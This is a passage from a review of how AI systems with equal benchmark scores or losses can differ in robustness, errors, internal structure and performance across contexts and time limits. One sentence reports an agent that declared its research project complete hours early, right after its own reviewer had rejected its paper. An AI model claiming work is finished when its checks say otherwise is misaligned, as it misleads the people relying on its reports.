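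Some of the fall in price may also reflect newer models' extra training on benchmark-style questions. With open models, researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving each model the same preparation, running them all on the same chips and counting the operations each needs to reach the chosen score. With closed models, usually only the developer can do this, so outsiders have to rely on prices.

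## Comparing transfer, errors and internal structure at equal accuracy

Two systems with equal scores on a familiar test can differ in how well they do on unfamiliar data, which questions they get wrong, and how they work internally. Researchers have studied the effect of unfamiliar data most closely in image classification, where many models learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

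### Accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared the accuracy of 204 models on ImageNet's standard test with their accuracy on changed data. One changed test, ImageNetV2, has new photographs collected by the original procedure. People do about equally well on both tests, but ordinary models do worse on the new one. Models with higher standard scores also tend to have higher scores on the new photographs, so a high score there may just reflect a generally better model. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined

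effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Here β is a trend fitted to ordinary models that gives the typical accuracy on changed data for a given standard score. If models that score 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on the changed data, a model with the same standard score that gets 70% on the changed data has an effective robustness of +7 points.

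The researchers fitted the trend to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the points then lie close to a straight line. If the line has a slope of 1, models that score 85% on the standard test usually fall to about 76% on the changed data. A model that falls from 85% to 74% is 2 points below that, so its effective robustness is −2 points, even though it scores higher on the changed data than the model with an effective robustness of +7.

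On ImageNetV2, the trend accounted for nearly all the variation among ordinary models, so model design made almost no difference beyond its effect on standard accuracy. Most techniques meant to make models robust didn't help either. The main exception was training on much more data, which added only about 1 to 2 points for the best models and nothing for some others.

Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse. Models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that used the hardest of several similar video frames. But those built on ResNet-50, a common design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than ResNet-50 without the special training. Their standard accuracy had also fallen, which lowered the accuracy the trend predicted for them. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend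 also reporting relative robustness, which is how much adding a technique raises or lowers a model's accuracy on the changed data.

### The choice of standard test

OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, seemed to be a breakthrough in robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that a typical model with 75% standard accuracy loses 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models with the same standard accuracy lose only 6, an effective robustness of about +6 points.

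To test whether the captions were responsible, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these photographs and captions using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The model trained on captions stayed roughly on the ordinary trend, and the researchers concluded that CLIP's advantage came almost entirely from its more varied training images.

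But CLIP's advantage also depends on which test is used as the standard. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the standard test was made from YFCC.

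This happens because models score lower on a standard test that differs from their training data, which lowers the accuracy the trend predicts for them on changed data. Suppose a model trained on web photographs scores 75% on ImageNet's test, 85% on a web test and 70% on changed data. If the trend above holds for both standard tests, the model's effective robustness is +7 points using the ImageNet test and −6 points using the web test.

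Shi and colleagues' correction is to predict accuracy on the changed data from both standard tests at once:

predicted log-odds = w₁ × log-odds on test 1 + w₂ × log-odds on test 2 + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. For CLIP-style models trained on 15 million images from LAION, another web collection, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. On a test of art, cartoons and other renditions, the share of variation that the prediction explained rose from 22% to 98%. The correction also worked fairly well on models left out of the fit. For larger CLIP models trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although these models still beat the prediction by 7.5 points on the renditions.

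Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models have no real gain in effective robustness. That is right under their definition, but CLIP still has a practical advantage. If varied training images help a model recognise sketches, accuracy on a test drawn from those images partly reflects the same benefit, and controlling for that accuracy removes the benefit from the result. Someone who needs to classify sketches should still prefer the model that does it better. The corrected figure is more useful for testing whether a training method adds anything beyond what its data provide. Calculating it requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models.

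### Luck and training stage

Even with a suitable standard test, a comparison at a single accuracy level can depend heavily on which training runs the researcher uses. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compared two ways for a small image model to learn from a pretrained "teacher". Ponnock fine-tuned one group of models from the teacher's weights. The other group started from random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on information from the others.

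Ponnock also uses the term "effective robustness", but defines it as accuracy on changed data divided by standard accuracy. Three models that copied attention were trained identically except for their random seeds. When each reached a standard accuracy of about 82.5%, their ratios ranged from 43.7% to 48.0%. Compared with fine-tuned models of the same accuracy, one was 2.4 points less robust and another was 3.9 points more robust. A study with one run of each kind could therefore have favored either method.

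The stage of training mattered too. Two versions of a fine-tuned model had almost the same accuracy (87.10% and 87.18%), but one was partway through its training schedule and the other had finished a shorter one. Their ratios differed by 2.0 points, in favour of the version that was still partway through.

Stopping training when accuracy levelled off caused a larger problem. The models that copied attention were then 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points less robust than the fine-tuned models with the same seeds. With the full planned training, the gaps were 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points. Ponnock explains this as robustness maturing later than accuracy, but that explanation depends partly on using the ratio. By Taori and colleagues' definition, effective robustness fell with longer training, because the accuracy predicted by the trend rose faster than the models' actual accuracy on changed data.

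These results come from small models and only three seeds, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. But they are a good reason to distrust a 2- or 3-point difference between two individual models matched on accuracy.

### Language models at equal loss

Researchers often match language models on loss instead of accuracy, because loss changes smoothly as a model improves and can therefore be matched much more finely than a benchmark score. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 7.4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

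Researchers disagree about whether two models with the same loss are equally capable. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that loss predicts performance on other tasks regardless of model size. It also checked published results for four sizes of Meta's LLaMA models, and most of the points fell on the same trend. The exception was the largest model, which did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in training, perhaps because of how the original charts had been smoothed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve. Its models were too small to solve many mathematics or programming problems, so for those problems it measured how well they predicted the correct answer.

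Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They rely on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the pattern holds across changes in size, training settings and architecture as long as the training data stay the same. The pattern may fail without this condition. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared open models from different developers and found that models with the same loss could perform differently on the same tasks.

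Other studies found differences even with the same training data. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial text generated from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Among models near that minimum, larger ones did better on new classification tasks, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on three kinds of text. They also trained a model to keep its loss low while becoming less useful for other tasks. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size, but on one new task it scored 83% and the normal model 90%.

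*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in models of real text, which, unlike the models above, are not close to the best possible loss. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. On trivia and common-sense questions, error rates closely followed training loss. On school mathematics, models that used more computation per token did better at the same loss. Adding more experts kept reducing the loss, but beyond some point it made performance on mathematics worse. This pattern remained after further training by reinforcement learning, and also when the models made more attempts at each problem.

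Models with nearly equal loss can also differ in how much they gain from later training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the loss of a one-billion-parameter model, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a very deep model with a new design called Keel did better on other tasks than one with a standard design and slightly lower training loss.

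One reason for such differences is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't require much reasoning. Suppose only 2% of them do, and a new design reduces the loss on those by 0.5. The average loss then falls by 0.01, which takes perplexity from 7.40 to 7.33. If the new design is also worse by 0.01 on all the other tokens, the old and new models have practically the same perplexity. Matching models by loss on the same data therefore matches their general knowledge of language and facts fairly well, but their reasoning poorly.

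### Looped models

The clearest claims of better reasoning at equal loss concern looped models, which run the same layers several times. A 12-layer model that runs its layers twice does about as much computation per token as an ordinary 24-layer model, but has about half the parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same 250 billion tokens of text. They also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made successive blocks of layers similar, so that it resembled a looped model without reusing its layers. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns are percentage scores.

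| | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 24 layers, loop-like | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The loop-like model is the best evidence because its perplexity almost exactly matches the ordinary model's, while its score on word problems is 7 points higher. However, it was the best of five versions with different settings. The other four scored between 31.0 and 32.8 on word problems, which are much smaller gains over the ordinary model's 29.3. Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and ordinary models at many points during training. At equal loss, they recalled facts about equally well, but the looped models did better at reading comprehension and word problems.

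In a newer study, *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) found no clear benefit from looping. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, matching them on computation instead of loss. Looping made the loss worse. For example, a four-loop model with 410 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with a billion. On word problems and simple reasoning tasks, they found no consistent differences beyond the variation between runs, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved.

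The two results are compatible. If looped models reason about as well as ordinary models despite having worse loss, they may still reason better than ordinary models with the same loss. The newer models were also much smaller or trained for less time. Even the largest runs used roughly a quarter of the computation in Saunshi and colleagues' main experiments, so the newer models may have been too weak at mathematics to show a difference.

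*Inside the Loop* (2026) compared models of equal depth on an artificial task that requires following a chain of steps. With identical training, looped models solved it and ordinary models didn't, even with eight times as many parameters. Ordinary models could also solve it if they trained with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each training step) or got extra guidance, so looping made the skill easier to learn on this task but wasn't necessary.

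### Whether systems make the same mistakes

Two systems that both score 80% may fail on the same questions or on quite different ones. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading, because accurate systems agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measure error consistency, which corrects for accuracy using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

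κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, two systems with 80% accuracy should both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

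This matters to anyone who uses one system to check another. At 84% agreement, both systems are wrong on 12% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. System B shares 12 of every 20 errors that system A makes, so only 8 would show up as a disagreement in correctness, rather than 16.

Geirhos and colleagues found that different image classifiers made very similar errors, but that the classifiers' errors matched people's only a little more often than expected by chance. They took this as evidence that people and the classifiers of the time used different strategies.

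A positive κ doesn't by itself show that two systems share a strategy, because it can also arise when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test is so easy that both systems get everything right, and each scores 60% on the other half, with unrelated errors. Both then score 80% overall and agree on 76% of questions, which gives a κ of 0.25. It helps to compare the κ between two systems with the κ between separate training runs of the same design. If systems A and B agree as much as two runs of A do, their errors are no evidence that they work differently.

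Stronger language models also make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Two models with matching scores may therefore be less independent than we would expect from their having different makers.

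### Different internal structure

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* compares 20 pairs of networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then trained on all ten. A pair counted as matched if the two accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other and both were at least 97%. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met these criteria.

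The study compared the networks' internal representations, the patterns of activity that images produce inside them. It used centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks match in which images they represent as similar. The difference is 0 if they match perfectly, and it averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the difference was still 0.190 after five times as much shared training on the same images.

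The matched pairs' disagreement rate of about 3% is close to the maximum possible. When all 20 pairs had finished the shared training, the networks were wrong on about 1.4% and 1.5% of images, so they could disagree on at most 2.9%, and they disagreed on 2.7%. If the error rates and the disagreement rate describe equally difficult images, κ was about 0.1 or less, and the networks made mostly different mistakes.

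Networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. A standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks placed the numbers around circles. Some then added the two numbers' angles (the "clock" algorithm). Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and worked out the answer from its direction (the "pizza" algorithm). Small changes in the design or training settings could change which algorithm a network learned.

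Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the two sums are different. The networks got around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. Both kinds of network could add almost perfectly, so you couldn't tell from their scores which algorithm they used.

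Whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more general method, which combines approximate information from several circles. Researchers who say that two systems "work differently" should therefore state the level of detail at which they are comparing them.

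### Evidence that representations converge

Better models also appear to have more similar internal representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models by checking whether images that were close neighbours in one model's representation were also close neighbours in another's. Models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other than models that did badly. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because they are all learning about the same world.

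This is consistent with the results on digits and modular addition, because models can become more alike as they improve and still differ when their scores are equal. The similarity between language and vision models was low, at most about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or an important difference. Models also often have similar designs and training data, which could make them more alike for reasons that have little to do with performance.

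The result also depends on how much adjustment the comparison allows. Researchers often reweight a network's representation to fit human behaviour or brain activity, then treat the best-fitting network as the most humanlike. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this approach with 20 vision models. They used each model in turn to generate artificial "human" judgments about which of three images was the odd one out, then refitted all 20 models to those judgments. Even with millions of judgments, the model that generated them fitted best less than 80% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The best-fitting model is therefore often the wrong one, so predicting behaviour well is limited evidence about internal structure.

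### When an internal difference matters

An internal difference is evidence of a difference in capability if it affects what a system can do or how easily it can learn. One way to check is to change the internal feature and see whether performance changes, as Ponnock did with the models that copied attention. Different parts of an image drew on the same information less often in these models than in the fine-tuned ones, which might have explained why they were less robust. Ponnock reduced this overlap further, by up to half of the original difference between the groups. At matched accuracy, average robustness changed by less than one point at every strength tested, with no consistent trend. The reduced overlap is therefore unlikely to cause a large gap in robustness, but with three seeds the experiment couldn't rule out an effect of a few points.

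Another way to compare systems is to test how easily a classifier can learn from their internal representations. In the digit study, the researcher froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on each one's representation. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers for the two learning orders differed by about 0.6 points on average. With 500, the difference was 0.09 points, small enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence. Both kinds of network thus contained practically the same information about the digits, but classifiers learned it slightly more efficiently from one kind when examples were scarce.

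Liu and colleagues found much larger differences in transfer, which went with an internal property called flatness. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters barely affect its loss. Among their models with equal loss, flatter ones did better on new tasks. In one comparison, a normally trained model scored 55.7% on a new task, while a deliberately damaged one scored 50.2% and was more than twice as far from flat. They also proved, for a very simple artificial language of brackets, that the flattest solution learns the feature needed for a new task. For real language models, flatness is a plausible explanation of better transfer but still needs direct tests.

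In Kumar and colleagues' study, two networks drew the same skull equally well. The more orderly network was easier to change in meaningful ways, which may or may not help it learn. Researchers could test this by training both networks to draw a series of new pictures and comparing how much training each needs to reach the same accuracy.

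## How capability changes with context and what an average hides

Two systems with the same score are matched only in the context of the test, meaning its instructions, tools, time, computing budget and surroundings. If any of these changes, one system may outperform the other. Evaluators usually respond by averaging over several contexts. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue more radically that intelligence belongs to the agent and its context together rather than to the agent alone.

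### Otto, Notto and Wotto

Their argument adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. It compares three men with Alzheimer's disease who can't remember routes. Otto walks from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum by turning at random and avoiding the traffic, and the regular street grid gets him there eventually. Notto makes the same kind of trip with directions in a notebook and arrives much sooner, but without the notebook he would do no better than Otto. Wotto is hiking in the woods, has lost his phone and wants to get back to his car. He has neither a notebook nor a street grid to guide him, so he only wanders.

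Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition implies that something would happen under the right conditions, as a fragile glass would break if struck. If Wotto were disposed to navigate, he would find his way when placed in the woods, but he doesn't. So either he lacks the disposition, or we have attributed it to the wrong thing.

Barack and Jaegle use an "autofink test" to decide what has a disposition. Philosophers call something a fink if it stops a disposition from showing itself, such as a device that cuts the current whenever someone connects a wire to a battery. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink, because a thing that prevents the response by itself never had the disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone, so the disposition belongs to all three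 together. In the same way, they say, the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan rather than to Otto alone.

It is hard to accept that a change in performance means a change in what has the ability. We could just as well say that all three men can find their way around a street grid and that none of them can find his way through a forest. Both facts would then be about the men, and we would predict the same behaviour. Barack and Jaegle say they are "sanguine" about a view on which the agent is what they call the agent-in-context. Under either description, an evaluator would name the context whenever reporting an ability.

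### Is carbon dioxide part of the plant?

Barack and Jaegle raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant can't produce oxygen without carbon dioxide, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant. Why, then, should the streets of Manhattan be part of what is intelligent? They call this problem profound and admit that the autofink test can't solve it, because the test counts everything a task requires, including the air.

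They reply with a "specificity condition", under which something outside the agent belongs to the intelligent system only if it isn't present for every type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but also to play tennis and do mathematics, so oxygen is a background condition. The street grid helps him navigate but does little for his tennis, so it can count as part of the system. The agent is also present in every task, but they exempt it because asking what belongs to an agent's context already assumes an agent.

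This condition excludes Otto's oxygen, but it may not exclude the plant's carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide matters far more for producing oxygen than for other things a plant does, such as taking up water, so the condition seems to make it part of the system. The condition also has odd results for general-purpose tools. It counts Notto's notebook as part of the system if he uses it only for directions, but may exclude it, like oxygen, if he also keeps recipes and appointments in it. It would exclude a tool for running code that an AI agent uses on every task for the same reason. Barack and Jaegle claim only to capture the central cases, so these examples don't refute them. But an evaluator deciding whether to count a tool as part of the system will need other grounds.

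### Are intelligences comparable?

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no single measure can rank agents across contexts. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has outdone his rivals in one of the hardest trades of his time, but George makes far better tools with far less effort. George would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test but would be lost in Fred's world. Raising both in George's world wouldn't show who is more intelligent, because Fred's success depended partly on traits that suited his own time, such as a willingness to obey a master for years.

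They infer that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense, since there is no such thing as performing tasks in general. But they accept that evaluators can compare agents on a stated task in a fixed context, or across contexts after choosing weights. They also deny that every small change creates a new context, which would make Otto in the morning incomparable with Otto in the evening, though they don't say which changes matter. They rule out a single ranking for all agents, tasks and contexts that requires no such choices. The impossibility of that ranking follows from simple arithmetic, so we can accept it without accepting their view of what has the ability.

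### What averaging does

Suppose system A answers every question on a mathematics test when it has a calculator and none when it doesn't, while system B answers half the questions either way. Barack and Jaegle use the same numbers for two tests. If w is the weight on the questions with a calculator, the averages are

A: w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

B: w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.5

The two systems tie at equal weights, and A leads only if the calculator questions count for more than half. More generally, if A leads by a points in one context and trails by b points in the other, A has the higher average whenever the weight on the first context exceeds b/(a + b). A system that leads by 10 points and trails by 2 needs a weight of more than one-sixth on the context where it leads. This break-even weight is often more useful than the average because readers can judge whether their own use is above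 or below it.

The tie also hides how best to use the two systems. Using A when a calculator is available and B when it isn't gives an average of 0.75 if the two conditions are weighted equally. A's failures are also easy to plan for, since they all happen without a calculator, while B's could happen at any time. For this reason, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a weaker system with systematic failures can be much easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures.

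A system dominates another if it does at least as well in every context and better in at least one. We can then rank it higher without choosing specific weights, because its average score will be higher as long as every context gets some weight. Here are three systems' scores in three contexts.

| | Ten minutes | Two hours | Two hours, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 50% |
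| C | 60% | 75% | 55% |

A dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so their order depends on how much the ten-minute condition counts.

Dominance often fails to rank two systems, and it fails more often as the evaluator adds contexts. If two systems each had an even chance of leading in any context, independently of the others, one would dominate in half of all comparisons with two contexts but in only one in 512 with ten. The decline is less steep for real systems, because a strong system tends to lead in many contexts at once. Measurement error can also prevent a system from dominating. A system that leads by 10 points in nine contexts and trails by 0.3 in the tenth doesn't strictly dominate, so it makes sense to treat differences within the margin of error as ties.

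### Time limits

On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, whether AI agents or human experts led depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. An average over these budgets would have depended mostly on how many short and long ones METR included.

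Those results are about models from 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. People kept an advantage on some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

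The time allowed can change which of two AI systems scores higher. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models an hour for each of 85 hard tasks that involved repairing or rebuilding scientific software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% and OpenAI's Astra 63.1%. These scores are close enough that the order is uncertain, especially as Fable had only one attempt per task. But after ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6% and Fable 25.9%, and Fable caught up only after about 31 minutes. The two systems are therefore not matched for someone who needs answers within ten minutes. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, also found an early advantage for Astra, which led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full one.

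A ten-minute score and a one-hour score may not measure the same thing. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for each data-science task, on the grounds that producing a decent first version quickly and improving it step by step are different capabilities. If that is right, averaging over time limits mixes them, and reporting each score separately is better.

Extra time can also change what a system is best at. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write new tasks for training AI models, starting from existing ones. When the evaluators raised the time limit for one agent, kimi-k3, from 45 to 180 minutes, its overall score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and its best area changed.

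| Source of the original tasks | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.18 | 0.62 |

With 45 minutes, the agent looks like a specialist in AutomationBench. With 180, it does best on Terminal-Bench-Science.

An average gain can also come from very few tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran an agent based on GLM 5.3 Flash on 16 physics design tasks, first with two hours and up to 40 checks of its designs, then with four hours and up to 60. The mean score rose from 9.8% to 15.0%, but two tasks accounted for most of the increase. On another task, the agent used 60 checks instead of five and produced a worse design.

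### Instructions and tools

Telling an agent how long it has can affect how it works from the start. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave one agent prompts that differed only in the stated time limit and in the reminders of how much time was left. After the same number of hours, the agent's results varied considerably with the limit, probably because an agent told it has more time explores more approaches before it settles on one.

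Geng and colleagues calculated the ten-minute ScienceIDE scores from the one-hour runs rather than running the models again with a ten-minute limit. A model given an hour may sensibly spend the first ten minutes reading the code. Fable might therefore score higher than 25.9% if it were told it had only ten minutes, and Astra's lead might shrink.

Agents also differ in how much of their time they use. On *OWE-Bench*'s aircraft design task, Anthropic's Opus often stopped after about an hour, although it had four. Some other agents worked past their best design and submitted a worse one. *OWE-Bench* also compared one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs. The full-length run scored 13 points higher on model training and 7 to 8 points higher on the building and aircraft designs, but the two tied on page layout and gap-filling. How much a system gains from more time therefore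 depends on the task as well as the system. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, the gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining time on retries and repeating similar experiments.

An evaluator can make an agent continue when it stops early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The same study mentions that the operators of the PostTrainBench leaderboard prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do under supervision, but it probably overstates what the model would do alone, and a model that needed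 no prompting would deserve some credit for that.

Tools and supporting software can have an even larger effect, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The lack of external tools on WeirdML may also be one reason the recent acceleration in AI progress doesn't appear there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of setup. But WeirdML had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so an acceleration there could have gone unnoticed.

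A model's context also includes the people who work with it. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them spend eight hours making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6. This 1.8-fold speed-up comes from a pilot with a single task and applies to people and models working together, so it could be quite different for people who know the work better or worse than these participants did.

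### Rating what each task demands

One alternative to averaging is a capability profile, which reports a separate value for each kind of demand. The multi-axis version of Epoch's index does this with axes that researchers infer from many systems' scores. The ADeLe Team, which favours a different approach, points out that such analyses of language models have found one, two and three underlying abilities. The number depends on which models are in the sample. If every current model has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability explains none of the differences between them and the analysis will miss it.

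Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore chose the abilities in advance. They wrote the 18 ADeLe scales and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings agreed on by five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

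They estimated each ability using only the questions that demanded it at least as much as any other ability. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of the natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions. They calculated the model's accuracy at each level of demand and fitted an S-shaped curve, which crossed 50% at level 4.3.

The model's average accuracy on these questions was 62%. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, even though the model hadn't changed. The accuracy at each level wouldn't change, so the curve would stay the same and the ability would still be 4.3. This is the method's main advantage over an average, but it only protects against changes in the mix of questions. With a search engine, the model might answer many more of the hard questions, which would move the curve. A profile therefore still needs a label with the tools,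 instructions and time limit the model had.

The estimates are also less reliable for strong models. The best ones still solved a good share of the questions at the top level, so their curves cross 50% beyond the hardest questions in the set. To fit these curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20 with no successes and gave it half the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on that added point.

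Profiles can reveal differences between models with nearly equal averages. Llama 3.1 405B answered 68.3% of all the questions correctly, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 answered 69.8%. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step were stronger in logic and mathematics, even when they were small. More of the larger model's score therefore probably comes from knowledge, and more of the smaller one's from reasoning, so a law firm and an engineering firm might choose different models.

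A question's ratings help predict whether a model will get it right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple classifier to make this prediction from the ratings. They scored each classifier by the chance that it gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy, because that gives every question the same probability. The classifiers averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model that they fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored only 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks.

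These results are good evidence that the ratings capture something real about the questions. They are weaker evidence for the profiles, because the classifiers were trained on each model's record on thousands of rated questions and didn't use its 18 abilities. Romero and colleagues also found that the same level can be much rarer among people on one scale than on another, so a model with a 4 in logic and a 3 in attention isn't necessarily better at logic than at attention.

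### Matching profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues applied the same idea to office and manual work. They estimated profiles for six AI systems on eight broader abilities, such as language, social cognition and planning. They also asked 410 employees to pick the five capabilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and to divide 100 points among them. To combine the two, they calculated how suitable each system was for an activity with a weighted power mean:

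suitability = (Σ wₖ × θₖ^p)^(1/p)

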